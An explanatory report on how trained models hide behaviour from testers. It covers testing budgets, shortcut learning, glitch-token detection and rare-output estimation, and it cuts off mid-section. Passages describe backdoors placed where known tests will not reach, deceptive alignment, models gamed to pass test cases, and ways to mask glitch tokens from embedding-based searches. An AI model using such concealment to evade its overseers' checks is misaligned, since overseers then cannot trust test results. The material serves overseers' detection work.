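# Incidental opacity and adversarial concealment of causal pathways in trained models

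## What a hidden pathway is and how the cost of finding it is counted

Incidental opacity and adversarial concealment are two ways a trained machine-learning model can have behaviour that its testers miss. Such a model is a function from inputs, such as a photograph or a prompt, to outputs, such as a label or a reply. A training procedure produces this function by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model gives the right outputs on the training data. Many different functions would give the right outputs on that data. Whoever tests the model (the overseer, from here on) usually sees only its inputs and outputs.

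A trained model's output depends on chains of internal steps between input and output. Such a chain is a causal pathway if changing one of its steps would change the output on at least some inputs, and it is hidden if the overseer has not noticed it. Incidental opacity is hiddenness that arises as a by-product of ordinary training. Adversarial concealment is hiddenness that comes from optimization pressure against the overseer, meaning any process that keeps what the overseer misses and removes what the overseer catches.

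Either way, the overseer must search for a pathway that shows on only some inputs, and can submit only a limited number of inputs, called the query budget. The overseer needs to know how large the budget must be and whether to use it on random inputs or on inputs chosen by a guess. Software engineers worked out much of the arithmetic for ordinary programs in the 1990s, and it applies to trained models with few changes.

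### A model with a switch inside

It helps to split the model in two. An encoder turns the input x into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and the later steps turn that representation into an output. Suppose that something in the representation acts as a switch. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes such a model as

f(x) = g(x, z(x)),

where z(x) is the switch, equal to 0 or 1, and g is the rest of the computation. The inputs with z(x) = 1 make up the trigger set, and any one of them is a trigger. The notation assumes nothing about architecture. The switch could be a single unit or a pattern spread over thousands of them, or it could be no component at all, only an analyst's label for the inputs on which the model goes its own way.

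The overseer observes f(x) but not z(x). Tests cannot reveal the switch when every tested input has z(x) = 0 and the model answers each one exactly as a model without the switch would. Srivastava's formal condition for an unobservable switch is that g(x, 0) = g(x, 1) for every x outside the trigger set. Taken literally, this means that flipping the switch by hand on an ordinary input would not change the output. That condition is not quite the relevant one, because the overseer cannot flip the switch. Srivastava's proofs rely instead on the explanation given with the formula, that the safe and unsafe models give the same outputs outside the trigger set.

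This can happen without any secrecy. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers tested a self-driving car on a dataset with hardly any snow. The tests give almost no evidence of how the car behaves in snow, yet a customer who lives where it snows all winter encounters that behaviour on nearly every trip.

What the overseer can see depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions of access that most later work follows. Black-box access lets a tester submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations, the gradients (how the output would shift if the input or a weight shifted slightly) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is between the two, as when a tester can see the probabilities from which a language model samples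 its words. Access to training data, source code and documentation is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

Definitions of white-box access differ. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data as separate and also excludes custom fine-tuning. Because a tester can learn different things from the weights and from the training data, this report uses "white-box" to mean access to weights and activations, and names training data separately. In practice, outside testers often get neither. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added.

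### Where hidden pathways come from

Ordinary training can produce a hidden pathway. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned their positions and ignored what they looked like. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller than stars), and testing on similar pictures cannot show which one the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on data like the training data but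 fails elsewhere.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Without anyone intending it, the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

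A hidden pathway can also be one that survived testing. Developers usually train away or patch the failures that testers find, and the others remain. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) models this for conventional software, assuming that each failure a test exposes leads to a fix that removes one whole "failure region" of the input space. Suppose users would hit each of two such regions once in 1,000 inputs, but the tests hit the first once in 1,000 inputs and the second only once in 100,000. After 3,000 tests with repairs, the first region has about a 5% chance of surviving and the second about 97%. The process selects for failures that the tests rarely expose, even though everyone involved is trying to fix them.

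Training on a model's mistakes can likewise remove the common ones and leave the rare ones. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes this point about models that behave well in training and badly elsewhere. It argues that training would remove bad behaviour that came up often, so any that survives must be rare during training. As a result, old tests lose their value. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, observe that once developers have corrected the faults a set of tests was built to expose, there is no reason to think the tests still matter.

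Finally, somebody may put the pathway where the tests will not find it. A backdoor is a modification that changes a model's behaviour on trigger inputs and leaves it almost unchanged on the rest. A person who knows what the tests look like can choose a trigger that they do not contain. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the black-box tests can also adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw, which still appears on other inputs.

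For someone counting queries, these cases differ in whether the location of the trigger set depends on the overseer's tests. The star-and-moon network's trigger set follows from the training pictures and the architecture, so if the researchers had tested with randomly placed shapes from the start, it would have been the same and they would have found it sooner. The trigger set does depend on the tests when a failure has survived rounds of testing and repair, or when a backdoor's maker has studied the test plan. In those cases, better tests would have led to a different trigger set, quite possibly one that those tests would also miss.

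Whether anyone meant to hide a pathway is separate from whether the pathway changes in response to tests. Repair and retraining can hide failures from testers without anyone intending it. An engineer might also deliberately plant a secret phrase in a model as a joke, with no idea how anyone will test it. The phrase does not change in response to the tests, so testers are searching for a fixed target. ARC's subject is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Any intent in that case would belong to the model, which ordinary training produced. ARC says explicitly that treating the training process as an adversary is a modelling choice.

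### Random testing

Let ε be the trigger rate, the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution lies in the trigger set. Random testing means drawing queries from that distribution without any guess about where the triggers are. Each query misses with probability 1 − ε, so m independent queries all miss with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

The number of queries up to and including the first hit follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/ε. For ε = 0.001 the mean is 1,000 queries, but an overseer who stops at 1,000 still has a 37% chance of having seen nothing. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes m queries, where (1 − ε)^m = 0.05. Since (1 − ε)^m is close to e^(−εm) for small ε, m is approximately ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. Srivastava uses this approximation to get 2,996 queries for 95% detection at ε = 0.001 (the exact figure is one lower) and 4,606 for 99%. The number of queries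 grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of a miss shrinks, but it is proportional to 1/ε, so a pathway ten times rarer needs ten times as many queries.

| Chance that one query hits the trigger set | Mean wait for a hit | Queries for 95% detection | Queries for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
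| 10% | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic in reverse, to bound the rate of an event they have not observed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true rate may still be up to 3/n, at 95% confidence, for n above 30. So 3,000 random queries that all fail to trigger the pathway support the claim that the trigger rate is below about one in 1,000, but not that it is zero.

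That claim also holds only for the distribution the queries came from. Srivastava uses a second number, δ, for the trigger rate in actual use, and proves a lower limit on the error of any estimate of the risk in use from m random tests. If L is the difference in average loss between trigger and ordinary inputs, then for either the safe or the unsafe model the estimate will be off by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on average. For the driver in the snow, δ is close to 1. With ε = 0.001 and 100 tests, any estimate of that driver's risk can be wrong by nearly a quarter of the gap between the car's good and bad driving.

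These budgets are optimistic because they assume that a trigger always produces a bad output and that the overseer always recognises it. A language model samples its replies, so a trigger may produce the bad output only some of the time. If it does so with probability c, the effective rate falls to cε (Srivastava makes the corresponding substitution in the passive bound), and with c = 0.1 the 3,000 queries become 30,000. Frankl and colleagues explicitly assume that the overseer is a "perfect oracle". This assumption is reasonable for a program with an exact specification, but much less so for a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to some users than to others.

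The formula applies however the pathway arose, provided that the model is frozen and the queries are fresh draws. The pathway's origin does affect ε, its trigger rate under the test distribution. If the pathway is a by-product of training, this rate depends on the training data and may be high under some test distributions. If something has pushed the trigger set away from the tests, ε is low under those tests as a result, and the query budget of 3/ε grows as that pressure continues.

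### Targeted testing

Now let the overseer choose inputs by a guess. Most targeted testing amounts to drawing queries from a different distribution, one that puts probability q on the trigger set. Everything above goes through with q in place of ε: the chance of missing is (1 − q)^m, and the budget for 95% detection is about 3/q as long as q is small. (For large q the rule overstates the cost slightly. At q = 0.5 it gives six queries and the true number is five.) The gain over random testing is the ratio of the two budgets,

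(3/ε) / (3/q) = q/ε.

When the trigger rate is one in 1,000, even a guess that lands in the trigger set only 5% of the time cuts the budget by a factor of 50.

Frankl and colleagues reached the same criterion for software with a single failure region: targeted testing beats testing on typical inputs exactly when its hit rate is higher. They also allowed for cost, since a hand-picked test usually costs more than a random one. For small rates and a fixed budget, targeted testing then wins if the gain in hit rate, q/ε, exceeds the ratio of a targeted test's price to a random test's price. Boehme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, stress that systematic methods carry a cost of analysis that random testing avoids altogether. If a model answers thousands of queries an hour for a few dollars, the money spent on a day of an expert's time could pay for a lot of random queries.

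Spreading tests evenly across the input space makes them systematic but does not target them at triggers. Suppose the overseer divides the inputs into K equally likely classes and tests one input from each. The average chance that a test hits a trigger is still ε, as in random sampling, because the classes cover everything evenly. The most favourable case for systematic testing is the one where the triggers fill exactly one class. Then K systematic tests are certain to hit a trigger, while K random tests hit one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which is about 63% for large K. Hamlet and Taylor computed this advantage and found smaller ones in most of their other simulations. They concluded that dividing up the input space is worthwhile only when it leads to more sampling where failures can occur, which in the present notation means raising q.

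The value of a targeted test depends on the information behind it. With black-box access, a tester has only earlier answers and experience with similar models. White-box access adds gradients, which can steer a search towards inputs that change the output, and it sometimes lets the tester look for z itself. From the training data, a tester can learn which features went together and which inputs were missing. If the guess is wrong, q may be below ε or even zero, and if it is zero, no number of queries is enough. An overseer who doubts the guess can use random inputs for half the queries. At worst, this doubles the number of queries that random testing alone would need, and it keeps half the gain if the guess was right.

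Guesses work best against a fixed trigger set. If the set's location depends on the tests, the pressure can lower q as well as ε. Srivastava constructs trigger sets for which no choice of queries does better than random queries.

Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence. If a hundred targeted queries reveal no trigger, the tester's suspicions were unfounded, but the result puts no upper limit on the trigger rate in ordinary use. The 3/n bound applies only when the sample of queries resembles ordinary use.

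### A shortcut that is right 99.9% of the time

Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Suppose a classifier is meant to report whether a picture contains a cow but has learned to report whether it contains grass, and the two features agree in 99.9% of the overseer's pictures. The trigger set consists of the pictures where they disagree, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow, and ε is 0.001. The hidden pathway, from grass to "cow", operates on every picture, but it is invisible on 999 out of 1,000 because the intended rule would have given the same answer. Here the switch z is simply defined as 1 when the two features disagree, and no part of the network needs to compute it.

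An overseer who draws pictures at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. A test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the classifier would then look perfect. Even 3,000 pictures may not be enough for the overseer to understand the cause. If the classifier also mislabels 1% of pictures for unrelated reasons, the overseer will see roughly 30 ordinary mistakes and three that involve grass, with nothing to set the three apart.

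An overseer who suspects that the classifier relies on grass to recognise cows can test it on a picture of a cow on a beach. If the classifier always follows this shortcut, q is 1 and one picture exposes it, though a few more help rule out a fluke. Targeting reduces the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 1,000, so even if a staged picture takes 100 times as much effort as an ordinary one, the total effort is still ten times smaller. The stars and moons are a more extreme case. Position and shape always agreed in the original kind of picture, so ε was zero and random testing on such pictures would never have found the shortcut. When the positions were randomised, the network was wrong about half the time, so five pictures are enough for a 95% chance of detecting the shortcut.

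Thinking of the right shortcut to test is harder than testing it. An overseer with fifty candidate shortcuts can test each with one separating picture. That takes fifty pictures, far fewer than 3,000, provided that the real shortcut is on the list. Knowledge of the model can shorten the list. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image. But they also report that networks pick up high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Nobody would think to list those patterns from looking at the pictures.

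## Glitch tokens: inputs that training left out

A language model's vocabulary is a ready-made list of possible triggers. Before the model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from this fixed list, which can be common words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A vocabulary usually has between 30,000 and 260,000 tokens. The model has a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and the rest of the network works only from these vectors. If training has barely adjusted a token's embedding, any text containing that token feeds something close to noise into the network. The model may then misread the word, repeat itself or change the subject. Such tokens are called "glitch tokens".

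### How a token goes untrained

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a collection of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Developers usually run it on a smaller dataset than the model's training data, and often on a different one. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's data gets its own token, and that token gets almost no training.

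*Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, by Willison, reports that when GPT-4 was told to repeat " davidjl", with a leading space, it treated the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is a single token, probably because a Reddit user called davidjl123 made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Merging also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitromeFan" and " TheNitrome", a fragment formed while building the full name. In ordinary text the tokenizer nearly always merges this fragment into the longer token, so it hardly ever appears alone in the model's input.

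The most famous glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Cooper and Watkins described a set of strange tokens whose embeddings lay close to the average of all the embeddings. GPT-2 and GPT-3 models failed when asked to repeat these tokens, and one model reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give varying replies at temperature 0, a setting that should produce the same reply every time.

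### From the weights to a list of suspects

Cooper and Watkins found their tokens more or less by accident. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a three-step procedure for finding such tokens.

They begin with the tokenizer alone, decoding each token into text and tokenizing that text again. If the result is a different token, the original is "unreachable", meaning that no ordinary text produces it. They set these tokens aside, along with those that hold only part of a character's byte code, because neither kind is suitable for an automatic test prompt.

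Next they score the remaining tokens from the weights. Many models have two embeddings for each token, one for reading it as input and one for predicting it as output. Training text changes a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in that text. Weight decay, a common training step that shrinks the weights slightly at every update, often applies to all embeddings. The input embedding of an absent token therefore drifts towards zero or stays at its small starting value. The score for token i is the length of its input embedding, ‖E_in,i‖, and a low score suggests that the token was absent from the training text.

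Some models use the same vector for input and output, and there the length is a poorer guide. At every training step the model predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so training also moves the output embeddings of tokens that never occur. It moves them all in much the same way, and they end up sharing a direction. For these models Land and Bartolo take some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their embeddings to get a reference vector u. The score is the cosine distance

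1 − (E_out,i · u) / (‖E_out,i‖ ‖u‖),

which is near zero when a token's embedding points the same way as the unused ones.

In the last step, Land and Bartolo query the model about the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores. They put each token into three prompts that repeat it many times, so that the model would almost certainly predict it next if it were a normal token. They count the token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all three.

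They reported results for 24 open models. They flagged about 2% of each model's vocabulary, a share fixed in advance, but the number of flagged tokens they confirmed varied widely. They confirmed 6 of 1,280 for Jamba, 556 of 2,540 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 2,450 of 2,966 for one version of Qwen1.5. Typically they confirmed between 5% and 50% of the flagged tokens, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

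Comparing models supports their account of the cause. GPT-NeoX 20B uses a tokenizer trained on the same data as the model, and only 10 of its 993 flagged tokens were confirmed glitches. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and it had 178 confirmed glitches. Similarly, GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and had 200, compared with 49 and 67 for two sizes of GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

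### Three budgets for one vocabulary

OLMo allows a direct comparison of search methods, because Land and Bartolo also ran their test prompts on all 49,575 of its testable tokens. They confirmed 191 glitch tokens in the full set, and 175 when testing only the 993 tokens with the shortest input embeddings.

An overseer who samples ordinary text has a much harder time finding glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found that the number of times each token appeared in OLMo's training data varied over ten orders of magnitude. The most common token cannot make up more than all of the text, so the rarest make up at most one token in ten billion. If each of the 191 glitch tokens had exactly that share, about one in 52,000 passages of 1,000 tokens would contain one. This is only an illustration, since some glitch tokens are probably more common and any that never appeared in training may be rarer still.

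| Where the tests come from | Chance of a hit per test | Tests for a 95% chance of one hit | Result of the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of ordinary text, 1,000 tokens each (assumed rate) | 0.002% | about 157,000 | never complete |
| The whole vocabulary, in random order | 0.39% | about 780 | 191 found in 49,575 tests |
| The 2% of tokens with the shortest embeddings | 17.6% | 16 | 175 found in 993 tests |

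The overseer would need about 30 million passages to come across one particular glitch token in text, and would then have to notice one garbled word among a thousand. A request to repeat a token is easier to check because it has an exact right answer.

Most of the reduction in testing comes before anyone looks at the weights. Testing entries from the vocabulary list instead of passages of text raises the hit rate about 200-fold and makes each test much shorter. This requires only the tokenizer, which many developers publish even when they keep the model closed. Using the weights then raises the hit rate by a further factor of 46 (q/ε, the ratio of the two hit rates).

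The full pass finds every glitch token its test prompts can detect, while the flagged list missed 16 of the 191. Because the vocabulary is finite, an overseer can test every token and does not need to estimate how many glitch tokens remain. Each test in the table takes three prompts, so the full pass needs about 149,000 short prompts and the flagged list about 3,000. The full pass may well be practical for someone running the model on their own machines, but the flagged list is more attractive for someone who pays for each query to another company's model or checks a new version every week.

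### Glitch tokens in current models

Land and Bartolo compared models from 2024 or earlier, but Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens still cause unsafe outputs across model families and in commercial systems. They reported their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, tests every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, two versions of Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. The researchers asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classified the token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. By that standard, 29,451 of the 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B (11.9%) are glitch tokens. This is the lowest share among the ten models, and the highest is 19.5%, for an older Mistral model.

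The two studies use different criteria, so their numbers don't show that models have become ten times worse since 2024. Land and Bartolo counted a token only if the model gave it almost no probability under each of three very easy prompts. Tang and colleagues count a token after a single wrong answer, including on a letter-counting task, and language models often miscount letters even in common words. They think most of the counting failures are still specific to the token, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that task. If only failures to repeat the token are included, Qwen3.8-27B still has 16,884 glitch tokens, or 6.8% of its vocabulary.

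How much targeting helps depends on how a faulty token is defined. If the definition counts 11.9% of the vocabulary as faulty, 24 tokens picked at random have a 95% chance of including at least one, and even perfect targeting would raise the hit rate only about eightfold. The weights are much more useful to an overseer looking for the rare, severe cases that Land and Bartolo had in mind.

*GlitchPatch* also provides good evidence that the token itself causes the failure. The method replaces the glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. For example, a model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a fort-building game. When a space in the middle split the string into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons. Across the ten models, the replacement fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average. Splitting any string into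 smaller pieces probably makes it easier to spell and count, but the method also fixed 82% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat.

### How reliable the sign is

The length of an embedding depends on details of training that differ between developers. For example, the first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused input embeddings did not shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead.

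OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, its vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one used for GPT-4o. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the embeddings and found that many of the strangest tokens had unusually long vectors. These tokens included phrases from Chinese lottery and adult websites. A ranking that starts with the shortest vectors would have put them last. One reader commented that many factors affect a vector's length and that only further experiments could separate them.

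The tokens were still useful for testing GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer but does not have public weights. Finke asked it to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each, and it failed every time on 19 of them. Land and Bartolo had used the same approach on closed models in 2024. They took tokens that had failed in open models with OpenAI's tokenizer and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. An overseer with black-box access can therefore test a model on tokens that failed in a related one. This stops working when the developer changes the tokenizer, which is probably why tokens that caused errors in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models.

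Later researchers have tried to do without a fixed sign. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, relied on the observation that glitch tokens cluster together among the embeddings. Their search needed 73% fewer queries than trying every token, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, instead look for tokens that leave the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t and compute the entropy of its prediction,

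H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and P(v) is the probability that v comes next. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. From a starting token, the method uses gradients to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy.

Wu and colleagues compared all three methods on ten models, giving each method the same number of tests. With 1,000 tests per model, their own method found 612 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 554, and the clustering method found 41. With 2,000 tests, the numbers were 980, 886 and 93. The more elaborate search therefore found only about a tenth more tokens than the ranking, and on one of the Llama models the ranking was ahead after 1,000 tests.

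### Why targeting works here, and where it stops

A simple ranking finds glitch tokens well because the researchers already knew the cause. Missing training data makes the model fail on a token, and it also leaves that token's embedding short or pointing in the same direction as those of unused tokens. Nothing in ordinary training removes this evidence while leaving the failure in place, because training doesn't depend on whether anyone inspects the embeddings.

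Someone could easily hide a glitch token from Land and Bartolo's ranking by lengthening its input embedding to a normal length, without teaching the model anything about the token. A search through the whole vocabulary would still find it, because that search does not depend on the embedding's length.

Neither search extends far beyond single tokens. OLMo's 49,575 testable tokens form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so an overseer who suspects that some combination of two normal tokens causes trouble cannot try them all. Embeddings don't help either if each token is well trained by itself. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), a user describes Claude Opus 5 responding very strangely to the words "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. The user guesses that the model treats the message as an unfinished document and continues it. The message consists of some of the most common words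 in English, so a search for under-trained tokens would be unlikely to flag any of them, although Tang and colleagues cite the case as a sign that glitch tokens persist in current models.

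## Estimating very rare outputs of an ordinary language model

A search for glitch tokens produces a list of inputs that make a model fail, but the list does not show how often a user will run into one. For that, the overseer has to estimate the trigger rate ε, which is hard when the failure is too rare to appear in any affordable sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out this problem formally. They take a language model M, a known distribution of inputs and a specified output t, and try to estimate

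ε = Pr[M(x) = t]

when ε is far smaller than one over the number of queries they can afford. Nobody has hidden anything here. The model is an ordinary one, and t is just an output that it hardly ever gives.

Such outputs can still matter. If ε is 10^-8, a service that answers a billion messages a day will produce t about ten times a day. With random testing, an overseer would need about 300 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (the 3/ε rule). A single hit also gives a poor estimate of the frequency, because the relative error after k hits is about 1/√k. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 hits, or 10 billion queries.

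### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and r(x) its probability under the proposal. Then

ε = E_r[ (p(x)/r(x)) · 1{M(x) = t} ],

where the average runs over inputs drawn from r, and 1{M(x) = t} is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Each hit therefore counts as p(x)/r(x) instead of 1.

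Suppose the inputs are random eight-digit numbers and the model outputs t only on 77777777, so ε is 10^-8. An overseer who draws each digit as a 7 with probability 0.42 will get eight 7s about once in 1,000 tries. About 3,000 queries now give a 95% chance of at least one hit, and each hit gets a weight of 10^-8/10^-3 = 10^-5. Three hits in 3,000 queries give an estimate of (3 × 10^-5)/3,000 = 10^-8, which is the true value of ε.

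The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every trigger, but a single run can be badly wrong. If half of the trigger set's probability lies on inputs that the proposal almost never draws, most runs will give about half the true rate, and nothing in the results will indicate the problem. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find a failure, because one hit is enough. An expert who writes a prompt by hand may find a failure on the first attempt, but nobody can say what r(x) was for that prompt, so it doesn't help estimate the frequency. Wu and Hilton point out that any automated search for failures can become an importance sampler if these ratios can be computed.

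To know which inputs to favour, they use gradients, which require white-box access. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and at temperature 0 it outputs the token with the highest one. Their first method estimates how much each possible input token, at each position, raises the logit of t on average. It then draws tokens in proportion to

p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T),

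where s_i(x_i) is the average effect of token x_i at position i, and T controls how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. Because this method treats each position separately, it can miss a rule such as "the last two tokens must match". The second method scores whole inputs by the logit of t. It takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and tending to keep changes that raise the score.

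### Estimating from activations

An importance sampler that never finds a trigger returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate ε without finding a trigger. Their *quadratic logit decomposition* runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before the output step. It splits each activation vector into a component along one direction that matters for t and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder to turn n real vectors into n² synthetic ones. The estimate of ε is the share of these synthetic vectors that would produce t.

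If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the output, the number of inputs needed falls from about 1/ε to about 1/√ε. For ε = 10^-8, that is 10,000 instead of 100 million. If one part alone decides the output, the method saves no inputs. If the parts are not independent, the estimate is biased, and more samples do not remove the bias. When Wu and Hilton gave the method a larger budget, it improved for a while and then levelled off, but remained less accurate than importance sampling.

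They also tested a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the logit of t and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

In principle, the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, 2^-256. Wu and Hilton also hope that developers could make a failure rarer by training the model to lower its estimated probability. If the estimate came from importance sampling, this would amount to adversarial training on the triggers found, whereas an estimate from activations would not need any triggers.

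### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens and English words, and drew each token independently. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and gave each method roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Random sampling with that budget would usually never produce a given target token.

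Their main score punishes underestimates more than overestimates. For an estimate ε̂ it is

ε/ε̂ − ln(ε/ε̂) − 1,

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. They also reported the squared error of the logarithm, which is easier to interpret because it converts into a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
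|---|---|---|---|
| The same best-fitting number for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The importance samplers did best, and the random walk had the advantage on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

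These figures overstate how accurate all the methods would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the main score cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's output using the reference probabilities of the other target tokens. An overseer who needed the method would not have those probabilities, and so could not fit the same correction.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

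Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) used the same benchmark to test a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The method scores an activation vector by the logit of t minus the highest other logit, so t is the output once the score reaches zero.

The method starts with 2,000 activation vectors from real inputs and sets a threshold that 40% of them exceed. It discards the rest and copies the remaining vectors until there are 2,000 again. Then it moves the copies in small random steps, keeping them above the threshold and close to a distribution fitted to 65,536 real activations. It repeats this process, raising the threshold each round until it reaches zero. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round. An output with a probability of 10^-8 takes about 20 rounds,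 since 0.4^20 is about 10^-8.

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without fitting a correction, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. In the version that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, an estimate 100 times too high or too low costs about 16 points, and one 1,000 times off costs about 59. On the four-layer model, their method averaged 28 points, quadratic logit decomposition 47, the random walk 380 and the other importance sampler 707. The order from 2024 had reversed, largely because the importance samplers often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned zero. (Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.)

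Quadratic logit decomposition came first on all three models when underestimates were penalised more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An overseer mainly afraid of missing a dangerous output might reasonably prefer it. It is also 300 to 400 times faster than the new method.

The new method's errors vary widely from token to token, with a standard deviation between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the input distribution. The results also depend on what the method assumes about extreme activations. In a test with 12 hexadecimal target tokens on the two-layer model, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. When Parulekar and Liu replaced their fitted distribution with a bell curve, which makes extreme values much rarer, that share rose to 92%.

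Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest outputs. At a probability of 10^-9, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four hits, so the relative error is 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with fewer than 20 hits, their method no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition on the even-handed score.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

The methods described so far look for rare inputs to a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Deployed models usually sample their replies, so a harmful reply can also be a rare response to a common prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how often this happens.

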